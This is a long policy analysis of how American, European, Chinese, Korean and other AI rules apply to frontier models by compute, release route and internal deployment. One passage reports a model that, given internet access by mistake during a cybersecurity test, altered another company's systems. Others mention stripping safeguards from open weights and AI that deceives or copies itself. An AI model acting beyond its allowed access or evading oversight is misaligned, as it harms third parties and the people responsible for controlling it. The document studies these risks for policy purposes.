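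Lobbying probably mattered too. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the distillation of American models, and Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association campaigned against this. They argued that open models let smaller businesses adapt AI to their own needs and compete with the large labs. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese competition.

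MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from review. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. A contractor's configuration error gave the model access to the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing the weights does not make the new model less likely to attack someone's computers, but under the reported definition it exempts the model from the review.

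A common objection is that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so the model the government tested would differ from the one criminals use. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by distilling them or by fine-tuning them through the provider. This is true but only weakly supports his case, because distillation takes more work and usually gives a weaker copy, and a provider can refuse a fine-tuning job, which the publisher of open weights cannot do.

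The federal benchmark measures how good a model is at cyberattack, so the government can test a version without safeguards and learn what an attacker could do with it. Such a test is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw published weights if the result is alarming. Safeguards are easy to remove, which is a good reason not to rely on them and makes testing before publication more valuable.

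The other main reply concerns enforcement. A review has little force unless the government can restrict a model that fails, and the AI writer Tony Peng argues that a ban on published weights would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy responds that most people get open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all within reach of American law. A ban, he says, would drive the weights onto the dark web and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. To reach foreign developers and servers, he suggests cooperating with China and making review a condition of access to the American market.

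Peng is right about the people who matter most here, because a state hacking group or a careful terrorist needs only one copy and won't be put off by having to look for it. But his argument is about weights that are already public. When an American company such as Meta submits a model before publishing it, there are no public copies to track down, and the company can still withhold the weights or release the model through an API instead. The enforcement problem and the point about Chinese labs are good reasons not to expect much from a voluntary review of Chinese models, but they don't justify leaving out American developers who would take part.

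People also disagree about whom the exemption helps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that it could boost Chinese open-source companies. Some open-model companies fear it will hurt them because customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". If they are right, letting them volunteer their models for review would help them as well as the government.

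The exemption appears to still stand but may not be permanent. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, and Xinhua adds that an open model could face review after a jump in capability. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from left and right has since pressed the White House to publish the framework, which open-source developers had largely been unable to preview. In mid-October, Conner wrote that the public still did not know which models it covered. As long as the text is secret, the White House could end the exemption without telling anyone outside the companies concerned.

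### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. It had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would put frontier AI under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

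The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and, like California's law, includes operations from the developer's later work on the model. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good answers), the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Otherwise, a developer could avoid coverage by stopping the official training run just below the threshold, then continuing to train the model and calling it something else.

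The bill is less clear about a company that adapts someone else's model. If a startup downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10^20 FLOP, the new model's total is above the threshold because the count includes the original run. The startup would become a frontier developer if it "has trained" a frontier model, but the definition leaves unclear whether this fine-tuning qualifies, and the bill has no equivalent of the European one-third rule. The count omits the compute used to train a model whose outputs the developer used for distillation.

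Duties increase with the size of the company, including its affiliates, over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report on deployment, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
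| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organization |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. In the assessment of the largest companies, the independent organization must also judge whether the framework is adequate.

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company can build. But a developer has to exceed both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A lab could spend $3 billion of investors' money over three years, publish its models' weights and earn $15 million a year from support contracts. Its revenue over the period would be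 $45 million, so it would stay in the bottom tier. If it sold access to the same models for $200 million a year, it would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The revenue condition therefore favors open weights, though it doesn't mention them.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier version of the bill, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It exempted developers with $50 million or less in revenue from all the frontier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the July bill, even a lab with no revenue must produce a transparency report.

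### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted. The stated aim is to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and no others, taking account of factors such as "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

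Officials can raise the threshold as training runs grow, and because they can't lower it, small developers know that no future official will extend the law to them. But a one-way rule can't adjust for better algorithms. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year for the same ability. An ability that takes 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 2 × 10^25 in three years, well below the threshold. The Under Secretary would have to consider this efficiency gain under the bill's criteria but couldn't lower the threshold in response without asking Congress for a new law.

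The European Commission can designate such a model individually. The FRONTIER Act gives officials no such power, so its one-way rule lets them correct for models it covers unnecessarily but not for models it misses. The simplest fix would be to let officials make changes in both directions. If Congress doesn't trust them with that, it could let them add individual models based on test results.

### Releasing weights as a "substantial modification"

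The bill covers how a model is released in its definition of a substantial modification, which is a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a new feature. The developer must publish a new transparency report before or at the time of such a change.

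A company that has offered a model through an API for six months and then decides to publish the weights may therefore have to report on the model again. This is sensible, because a safety case that relied on monitoring users and closing accounts no longer holds once anyone can download the model. The bill also covers opening fine-tuning through an API, which raises a milder version of the same problem.

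The clause is weaker than it looks, however. It covers a release of weights only if the release "necessitates" a risk assessment, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for deciding when it does. The only risk assessments the report must include are those the developer made under its safety framework. Developers in the bottom tier don't need a framework, so a lab with little revenue could publish weights with a report that lists the languages the model supports but contains no assessment of catastrophic risk. The clause also gives officials no power to stop a release, however serious the risks an assessment finds.

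To stop a release, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order, which could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or "channels of access", so an order could forbid publishing a model's weights but leave its API available. This seems a good way to take the method of release into account, because compute determines which models the law covers and officials then restrict the method that makes a particular model dangerous.

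Emergency orders extend to modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Distillation is therefore covered, although it doesn't count toward the compute threshold. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working independently could apparently continue, so for open models the power is useful mainly before publication.

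The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls on those grounds, and a developer could challenge a final order in court.

It would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive duties on AI developers involving catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The California, New York and Illinois laws consist largely of such duties. States could still regulate companies that only deploy AI and could protect minors from AI systems, so most chatbot laws would survive. DLA Piper's *US Federal* reached a similar conclusion about the June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum expects problems for chatbot laws that dictate how a company trains or tests a model before release, because a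 court might treat them as rules on development.

The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years. The Institute for Law & AI opposed it, but said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill's emergency orders partly provide those stronger powers. The bill also specifies more precisely which subjects states may not regulate, but its preemption has no end date.

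### Prospects after the November election

Congress has been reluctant to pass AI legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes this to a lack of consensus and to Trump's opposition to regulation.

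Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the Democrats' victory in November. The morning after the vote, Hashim reported that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They would then control both chambers but fall short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. To pass a bill, they would need some Republican senators and probably Trump's signature.

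H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. A bipartisan bill built around a 10^26 FLOP threshold is a natural starting point for the new majority, since three states already use that figure and the largest developers have to comply with their laws. The preemption clause looks more vulnerable. Obernolte has long wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans will have less power to insist on the clause in a Democratic House.

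## China's test of service to the public, and the rules of other countries

China has had binding national rules on generative AI since August 2023. Whether they apply depends on whom a service reaches, not on the model's size or ability. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which apply to anyone who uses the technology "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC" (translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The official Chinese text, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), uses the phrase 境内公众, "the public inside the borders", which excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries.

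The same article exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A draft from April 2023 had no such exemption. Regulators added it after public comments, according to *平衡与发展* by 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The lawyers expected it to spare developers much of the compliance work during research and to reassure companies that only wanted AI for their own staff. Under the exemption, a Chinese laboratory could train the world's most capable model, use it internally and then sell access only in Europe without coming under the Measures.

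An API counts as a way of providing a service, but the Measures don't define "the public". A bank that buys API access for its own employees is exempt. It is less clear whether the company that sells the access is also exempt if all its customers are businesses like that bank.

### Filing and registration

The heavier procedure applies to public services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that can shape what many people think or get them to act together. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms use the same test. A chatbot that discusses any topic with anyone would almost certainly meet it.

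Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. A guide for companies in Guangzhou, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the steps for a large model. The company gets a form from the provincial internet office and assesses its own service. It then submits the assessment report with its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its additional content filters and some without, so officials can see what the model writes without those filters. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service passes, the national office reviews it again and issues a filing number. A service that fails the national review must file again.

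An app that directly uses a model someone else has already filed, "through an API or other means", only has to register with the local internet office. The company submits similar documents but no safety assessment report. This saves the state from assessing the same model hundreds of times. But it relies heavily on the original assessment, even though an app can give a model abilities that the model's own provider never offered, for example by connecting it to tools that run code.

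By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national regulator. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, filings rose by two-thirds and registrations more than doubled. Every app must show users its model's name and the filing or registration number.

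A trigger of this kind is easy to enforce, because a service has to be visible to reach the public. App stores help enforce it. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). The operator told developers that they lacked the licenses required under China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the Measures let the regulator have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. The regulator also runs campaigns against AI products that break the rules. The first phase of one in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 such products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to the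 July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

### Publishing and hosting weights

The Measures never mention open weights. They define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide generative AI services, and a service as something that generates content for the public. A company that only posts weights doesn't generate content for the public, because the people who download the weights run the model on their own machines. The most natural reading is that such a company has nothing to file, although no article expressly exempts it.

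The deep-synthesis rules might still apply. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that under these rules, "technical supporters" as well as service providers must file their algorithms if they can influence public opinion or mobilize people. A regulator could argue that a developer whose open model powers many such services is a technical supporter. The developer would then have to describe its algorithm and assess its safety, but filing would give it no control over copies of the model.

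Many Chinese developers that publish weights, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also run public chatbots, for which they have to file. The state has therefore usually looked at some version of the model. Its approval is for the chatbot, and the Measures require no further step before the company posts the weights.

A business that hosts someone else's open model for the Chinese public is a provider, with all the duties of one. It is responsible for what the model generates, must handle complaints and must stop illegal content when it finds it. Whether it must file or only register depends on the model. Running an unmodified copy of a filed model could count as using it by "other means", which would allow registration. A fine-tuned copy fits that wording less well because it is no longer the model the authorities assessed. If nobody has filed the model, as with many foreign ones, the host must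 complete the full filing itself.

| What a company does | Main procedure under the Measures |
|---|---|
| Runs a public chatbot on its own model | National filing with a safety assessment report |
| Sells an app that directly uses a filed model | Local registration without the report |
| Hosts an unmodified open model that its developer has filed | Probably registration |
| Hosts an open model that nobody has filed | National filing |
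| Only publishes weights | Apparently none |
| Uses a model only internally | None |

The first four rows assume a service that can influence public opinion, as a general chatbot can.

China's technical standards used to be stricter about hosts. Under the filing requirements in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), any provider building on another company's foundation model had to use one that had been filed. The national standard that followed in 2025 doesn't repeat this rule in its chapter on models.

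Chinese courts have become more lenient toward open-source developers. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes. According to a commentary in the Beijing News by Cheng Zijiao (2026), courts may find that a developer isn't liable for harm if it provided code modules free and open source and publicly explained their functions and safety risks. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a state television program, the Tsinghua University law professor Shen Weixing justified this partly by saying that such a developer can't control what others later do with its work. That is a fair reason not to hold a hobbyist liable for a stranger's misdeeds, but when a model could help build a weapon, the same lack of control is a reason to be more careful before publishing it. The opinion refers to code, so a court would also have to decide whether it covers weights.

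### What the safety assessment tests

Regulators wrote the Measures with false information, violations of personal data rights, data security problems and bias in mind, according to an official question-and-answer document, 抚顺市公安局's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. Zou, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, finds that the Measures focus on public-facing services and above all on the safety of the information they produce. A trigger based on service to the public makes sense for harms like these, because a false rumor or a call to protest matters to the authorities once many people see it, and a model that only its developers can use will not spread one.

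The details of the assessment are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud are among the organizations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
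| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by region of origin |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | Grossly unscientific answers |

A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups (core values and discrimination) and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them about the first two groups. At least 90 percent of the answers sampled from the model's raw output, before any filtering, must contain none of the 31 risks.

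Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in one bank and answer those in the other, which cover subjects including China's political system, culture and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't pass by having its model refuse to discuss politics at all. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. It must check its training data and may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

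None of the 31 risks explicitly mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some are broad enough to partly cover these dangers, such as endangering national security, endangering someone's health, or other content prohibited by law. A provider could include questions about nerve agents in its test bank, and a careful one would, but the standard doesn't require this. The pass mark is also badly suited to such questions. A model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent in ten of 1,000 answers scores 99 percent if the rest are acceptable. Averaging is reasonable for insults, because each one does limited damage, but one set of working instructions for a nerve agent could be enough for a catastrophe.

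The assessment also measures what a model tends to say rather than what it can do. A model that can explain in detail how to make pathogens more contagious would pass if it reliably refused to discuss the subject, even though fine-tuning could remove the refusals once its weights are public.

Some of the rules help against catastrophic misuse of hosted services. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must limit or end that user's access, keep the records and report to the authorities. It must screen what users type and watch for attempts to steal data. It must also keep its training systems separate from the systems that serve users, which makes leaks less likely. These duties have little effect on people who run their own copy of a model.

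The standard covers one kind of local copy, a model that a company puts on a phone. Users must activate the model through official channels, and the phone must carry a security module that checks the output and keeps logs. The model must also receive security updates when the phone is online. Three of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 were on phones. These requirements work as long as the manufacturer controls the software, but people who download open weights can choose not to install such a module.

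The Measures don't cover loss of control during internal use, because Article 2 exempts that period. The 2024 requirements did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the risk that models could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. This warning was in a chapter of general provisions and had no test attached. The 2025 standard has no such chapter.

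CSET doubts that the standard's stricter parts are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

### Proposals for a broader Chinese law

China has no general AI statute. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle, 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Standards for the whole life cycle could apply to training and internal use, which the 2023 Measures leave out. Wang named no threshold or date. The statement mentioned computing power, but as a resource that needs its own legislation, along with data and algorithms.

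The timetable for a comprehensive AI law looks loose. The State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on one, while the national legislature lists AI among projects it may take up if they are ready. In an interview with the legal newspaper 法治日报, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues for legislating field by field first and passing a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi also wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. If lawmakers follow that advice, a comprehensive statute could make the present trigger, service to the public, more permanent.

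Other experts want less procedure before a product launches. In October 2026 several institutes at Zhejiang University published their own draft AI law. Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to companies' complaints about overlapping compliance work, too many steps before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

Capability has entered the Chinese debate mostly through documents without legal force. In 2024, a group of Chinese legal scholars proposed that a future law should put stricter duties on "critical AI", a category that would include general-purpose models above certain levels of compute, parameters or use. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and creates no duty to test for either risk.

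The government has so far added rules for particular services instead. Measures on human-like interactive AI, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. Like California's chatbot law, they address a product's effects on its users, largely regardless of how capable its model is.

### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers AI in high-impact uses, transparency for generative AI, and safety duties for "high-performance" AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The safety duties matter most for catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an AI system counts as high-performance if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP. Its operator may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report the results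 to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The figure is the same as California's and ten times the European Union's. According to Asia Business Daily, the Korean government said in September 2025 that no model had yet reached the threshold, though it expected some to do so soon. South Korea therefore chose a threshold that applied to no existing model, which made the rule easy for industry to accept.

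Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that combines the compute threshold with additional risk-based criteria. The notice appears, from this summary, to cover only systems that meet both. If so, the extra criteria can exclude low-risk systems above the threshold but can't add risky systems below it, as with the one-way thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

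ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that under the Act's decree and guidelines, "developing" AI can include modifying it as well as creating it, so the Act treats some companies that adapt a model as its developers.

Other thresholds in the Act measure business size and reach. A foreign company without an address in South Korea may have to appoint a representative there if it meets any one of three conditions, which the US government's International Trade Administration lists:

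- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

These conditions have the same weakness as the European and American rules that count customers or revenue. A foreign laboratory that gives its weights away could easily meet none of the conditions, and the regulator would then have nobody in the country to ask about the model.

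The penalties are small. For the rules on high-impact AI, Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, and only for a company that ignores a formal order to correct the problem. The government also planned a guidance period before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critique from a privacy professionals' association, calls the framework "largely an empty shell". That seems harsh on the safety duties, since a large company might follow an official order to protect its reputation, even though $20,000 is trivial for anyone who can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

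### Japan, the United Kingdom and India

Japan and the United Kingdom have relied mostly on cooperation. Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has no compute threshold and no fines, though it lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies. The British government promised in July 2024 to pass a law covering developers of the most powerful models, which would have regulated AI by capability, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025, and a bill that Brazil's Senate passed a year earlier, classify systems mainly by how risky their use is.

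India briefly tried a stricter release trigger. In March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Startups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks. Almost any new model is under-tested in some sense, so the rule could have applied to a small company's translation tool as well as to a frontier model.

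## One model released five ways: which rules reach it

Suppose an American company trains Model A, a general-purpose model, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company exceeds every revenue and spending threshold in the laws above, employs people in Europe, and would sell to anyone, including the public in mainland China. Model A is good enough at cyberattacks to pass the National Security Agency's classified threshold. The table shows which rules would apply to Model A under each release route.

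| Model A (2 × 10^26 FLOP) | EU | California | US federal review | FRONTIER Act (bill) | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Probably | Yes | Only before a planned release | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Trusted partners | Yes, if one is in the Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the public can use it | Probably |
| Consumer app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
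| Open weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Apparently not | Probably |

The federal review misses most of what happens at the two ends of the table. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, developers can ask the government about models "under development", but the government's 30 days of access come just before a planned release to other trusted partners. If a company plans no release, there is no date to determine when that access starts. Nolan reports that officials also told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the company's staff could use Model A for months before the government sees it.

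Under the reported framework, the order of release determines whether officials can review the model. If the company sells API access in March and publishes the weights in June, officials can test the model before the March release, but they get no review if the company publishes the weights straight away.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets a developer sharing a model with trusted partners postpone its public transparency report if security requires confidentiality, provided the Under Secretary gets the report by the time the partners get the model. This would suit a company that lets an electricity supplier use the model to find weaknesses in the supplier's own software before attackers do. The federal review might complicate other partnerships. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter if the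 company also wanted British officials to test Model A.

China's answers depend on who the company serves. The company must file a public chatbot with the authorities, but it apparently has nothing to file if it posts the weights, even though anyone in China could then run the model. South Korea's answers are marked "probably" because the draft safety notice seems to add risk criteria to the compute threshold. The Korean duties fall on a system's operator, and it is unclear whether a company counts as one if nobody outside the company uses the system.

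Reading the laws shows their scope, but not whether companies obey them or whether anyone checks. South Korea's column looks much like California's, although Korean fines are tiny. The federal review is voluntary, but after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, declining it could hurt a company more than breaking Korean law. The federal column also relies on press accounts of an unpublished framework. Only evidence such as audits, fines, incident reports and employee testimony can show how the rules work in practice.

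### A model with a twenty-fifth of the compute

Suppose the same company trains Model B with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scores nearly as well as Model A on tests of dangerous tasks. The company might have found better algorithms, trained Model B on Model A's answers, or let Model B use far more compute on each answer. Ansari points out that the last method needs no additional training compute. Ansari assumes a hundredfold reduction in an illustration, so Model B's 25-fold reduction is not extreme.

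| Model B (8 × 10^24 FLOP) | EU | California | US federal review | FRONTIER Act (bill) | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Probably not | No | Possibly, before a planned release | No | No | No |
| Trusted partners | Documentation, if one is in the Union | No | Possibly | No | Probably not | No |
| API | Documentation | No | Possibly | No | Yes, if the public can use it | No |
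| Consumer app | Documentation | No | Possibly | No | Yes | No |
| Open weights | Copyright policy and data summary | No | No | No | Apparently not | No |

The European entries assume that the Commission has not designated Model B as posing systemic risk. If it did, the full safety duties would apply whether the company sold access or published the weights. Designation is the only mechanism in the table that could bring Model B under the rules because of its abilities, such as those in biology, but the Commission would first have to learn about them.

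California's rules, South Korea's rules and the FRONTIER Act don't cover Model B, however it is released, although the company that built it is already subject to all three because of Model A. The FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework for each of a company's frontier models, and Model B isn't one. The bill wouldn't require an incident report even if the company lost control of Model B. The one exception is that if the Commerce Secretary had already issued an emergency order against Model A, and the company had trained Model B largely on Model A's outputs, the order would normally apply to Model B too.

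The federal review might still cover Model B, because the executive order uses a cyber benchmark rather than compute. But the framework reportedly covers only "state-of-the-art" models, and Model B may not qualify if it performs only "nearly as well".

China's column stays the same. This is an advantage of a trigger based on release, since the rule still applies as training becomes more efficient. But the Chinese assessment focuses on what a chatbot says about politics and other people, so a provider could pass it without testing whether Model B can break into a computer.

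The open-weights row is the most worrying. If the company publishes Model B under a free licence, its only clear duties are a European copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Unless the Commission has designated the model, none of the six rules requires anyone to check before release whether it would help with an attack. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to evade the rules.

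### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

The version of a model used inside a company can be more dangerous than the one customers get. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's code, run programs and start training runs. Internal use can go on for a long time before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, updated in May 2026, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

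In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treat a model that only its developer uses. The four are the EU Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. For each, they asked whether internal use brings duties, when a developer must reassess a model that has changed, and what regulators can find out. They found weaknesses on all three points.

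The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it enforces this by banning noncompliant developers from deploying their models, and it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company that never releases its model can't break the ban. California's and New York's laws do cover internal use. They require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. If 40 researchers use Model A every day to write code, the company has to decide for itself whether that is extensive.

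**An assessment can become outdated as the system changes.** Customers want stable versions of a released model, but a company can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to new tools. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and changes it every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, even though no single change met the company's own criterion for a new disclosure.

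A company's choice of baseline can determine whether a series of small updates triggers a reassessment. Suppose a company reassesses a model whenever an update adds at least 5 points to its score on a hacking test, and it makes 12 weekly updates that add 2 points each. The score rises by 24 points without a reassessment. If the company instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, the third update triggers a reassessment because the score has risen by 6 points.

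Kwon and Casper think the European Code has the same weakness, because providers judge for themselves which changes are material. The Code is somewhat better than that suggests, because it requires an update when a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its previous safety justification. This seems to call for comparing the model with the version last assessed, rather than with the most recent version. A provider could still judge the total change too leniently, and the authorities would have trouble noticing.

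**Regulators may not know an internal model exists.** Users, reviewers and competitors may notice a problem with a public model, but an internal model has none of these. A regulator has to know that a company has a model the law covers before it can demand documents, and often only the company knows. New York partly deals with this by making large developers register with the state every two years. Regulators then know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. The list of companies is less useful than a list of models would be, since few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP and regulators could guess most of their names.

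Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Their study shows what the texts require and where the wording allows evasion, but it doesn't measure how many companies take advantage of that wording.

### The argument that the EU Act covers internal use

The EU Act never states plainly whether it covers a model that its developer keeps in-house. Pistillo argues that it usually covers such models. The argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as an interface and tools.

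1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the Union, and its definition of this includes supplying the system "for own use". A company that gives its Paris staff an internal coding agent has therefore put a system into service.
2. The Act's rules for general-purpose models mention only placing on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
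3. A model needs an interface, and usually tools and permissions, before staff can do much with it. Most internal use therefore involves a system, and the duties for models apply.

The Act also covers systems abroad if their output is used in the Union, so it might apply to a company that runs its model only in California but whose American staff send an internal agent's research results to colleagues in Paris. Pistillo also argues that exempting only those internal systems built on general-purpose models would conflict with the Act's purpose, because the Act would then regulate a company's weaker tools and leave out its most powerful ones.

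The obvious objection is that the legislators included "putting into service" for systems but not for models, perhaps on purpose. The argument's use of Recital 97 can also be challenged, because a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo relies on this principle elsewhere to reject a broad research exemption based on a different recital. The likely reply is that Recital 97 explains what "placed on the market" means and so doesn't contradict the article. That seems right, but no court has decided the point.

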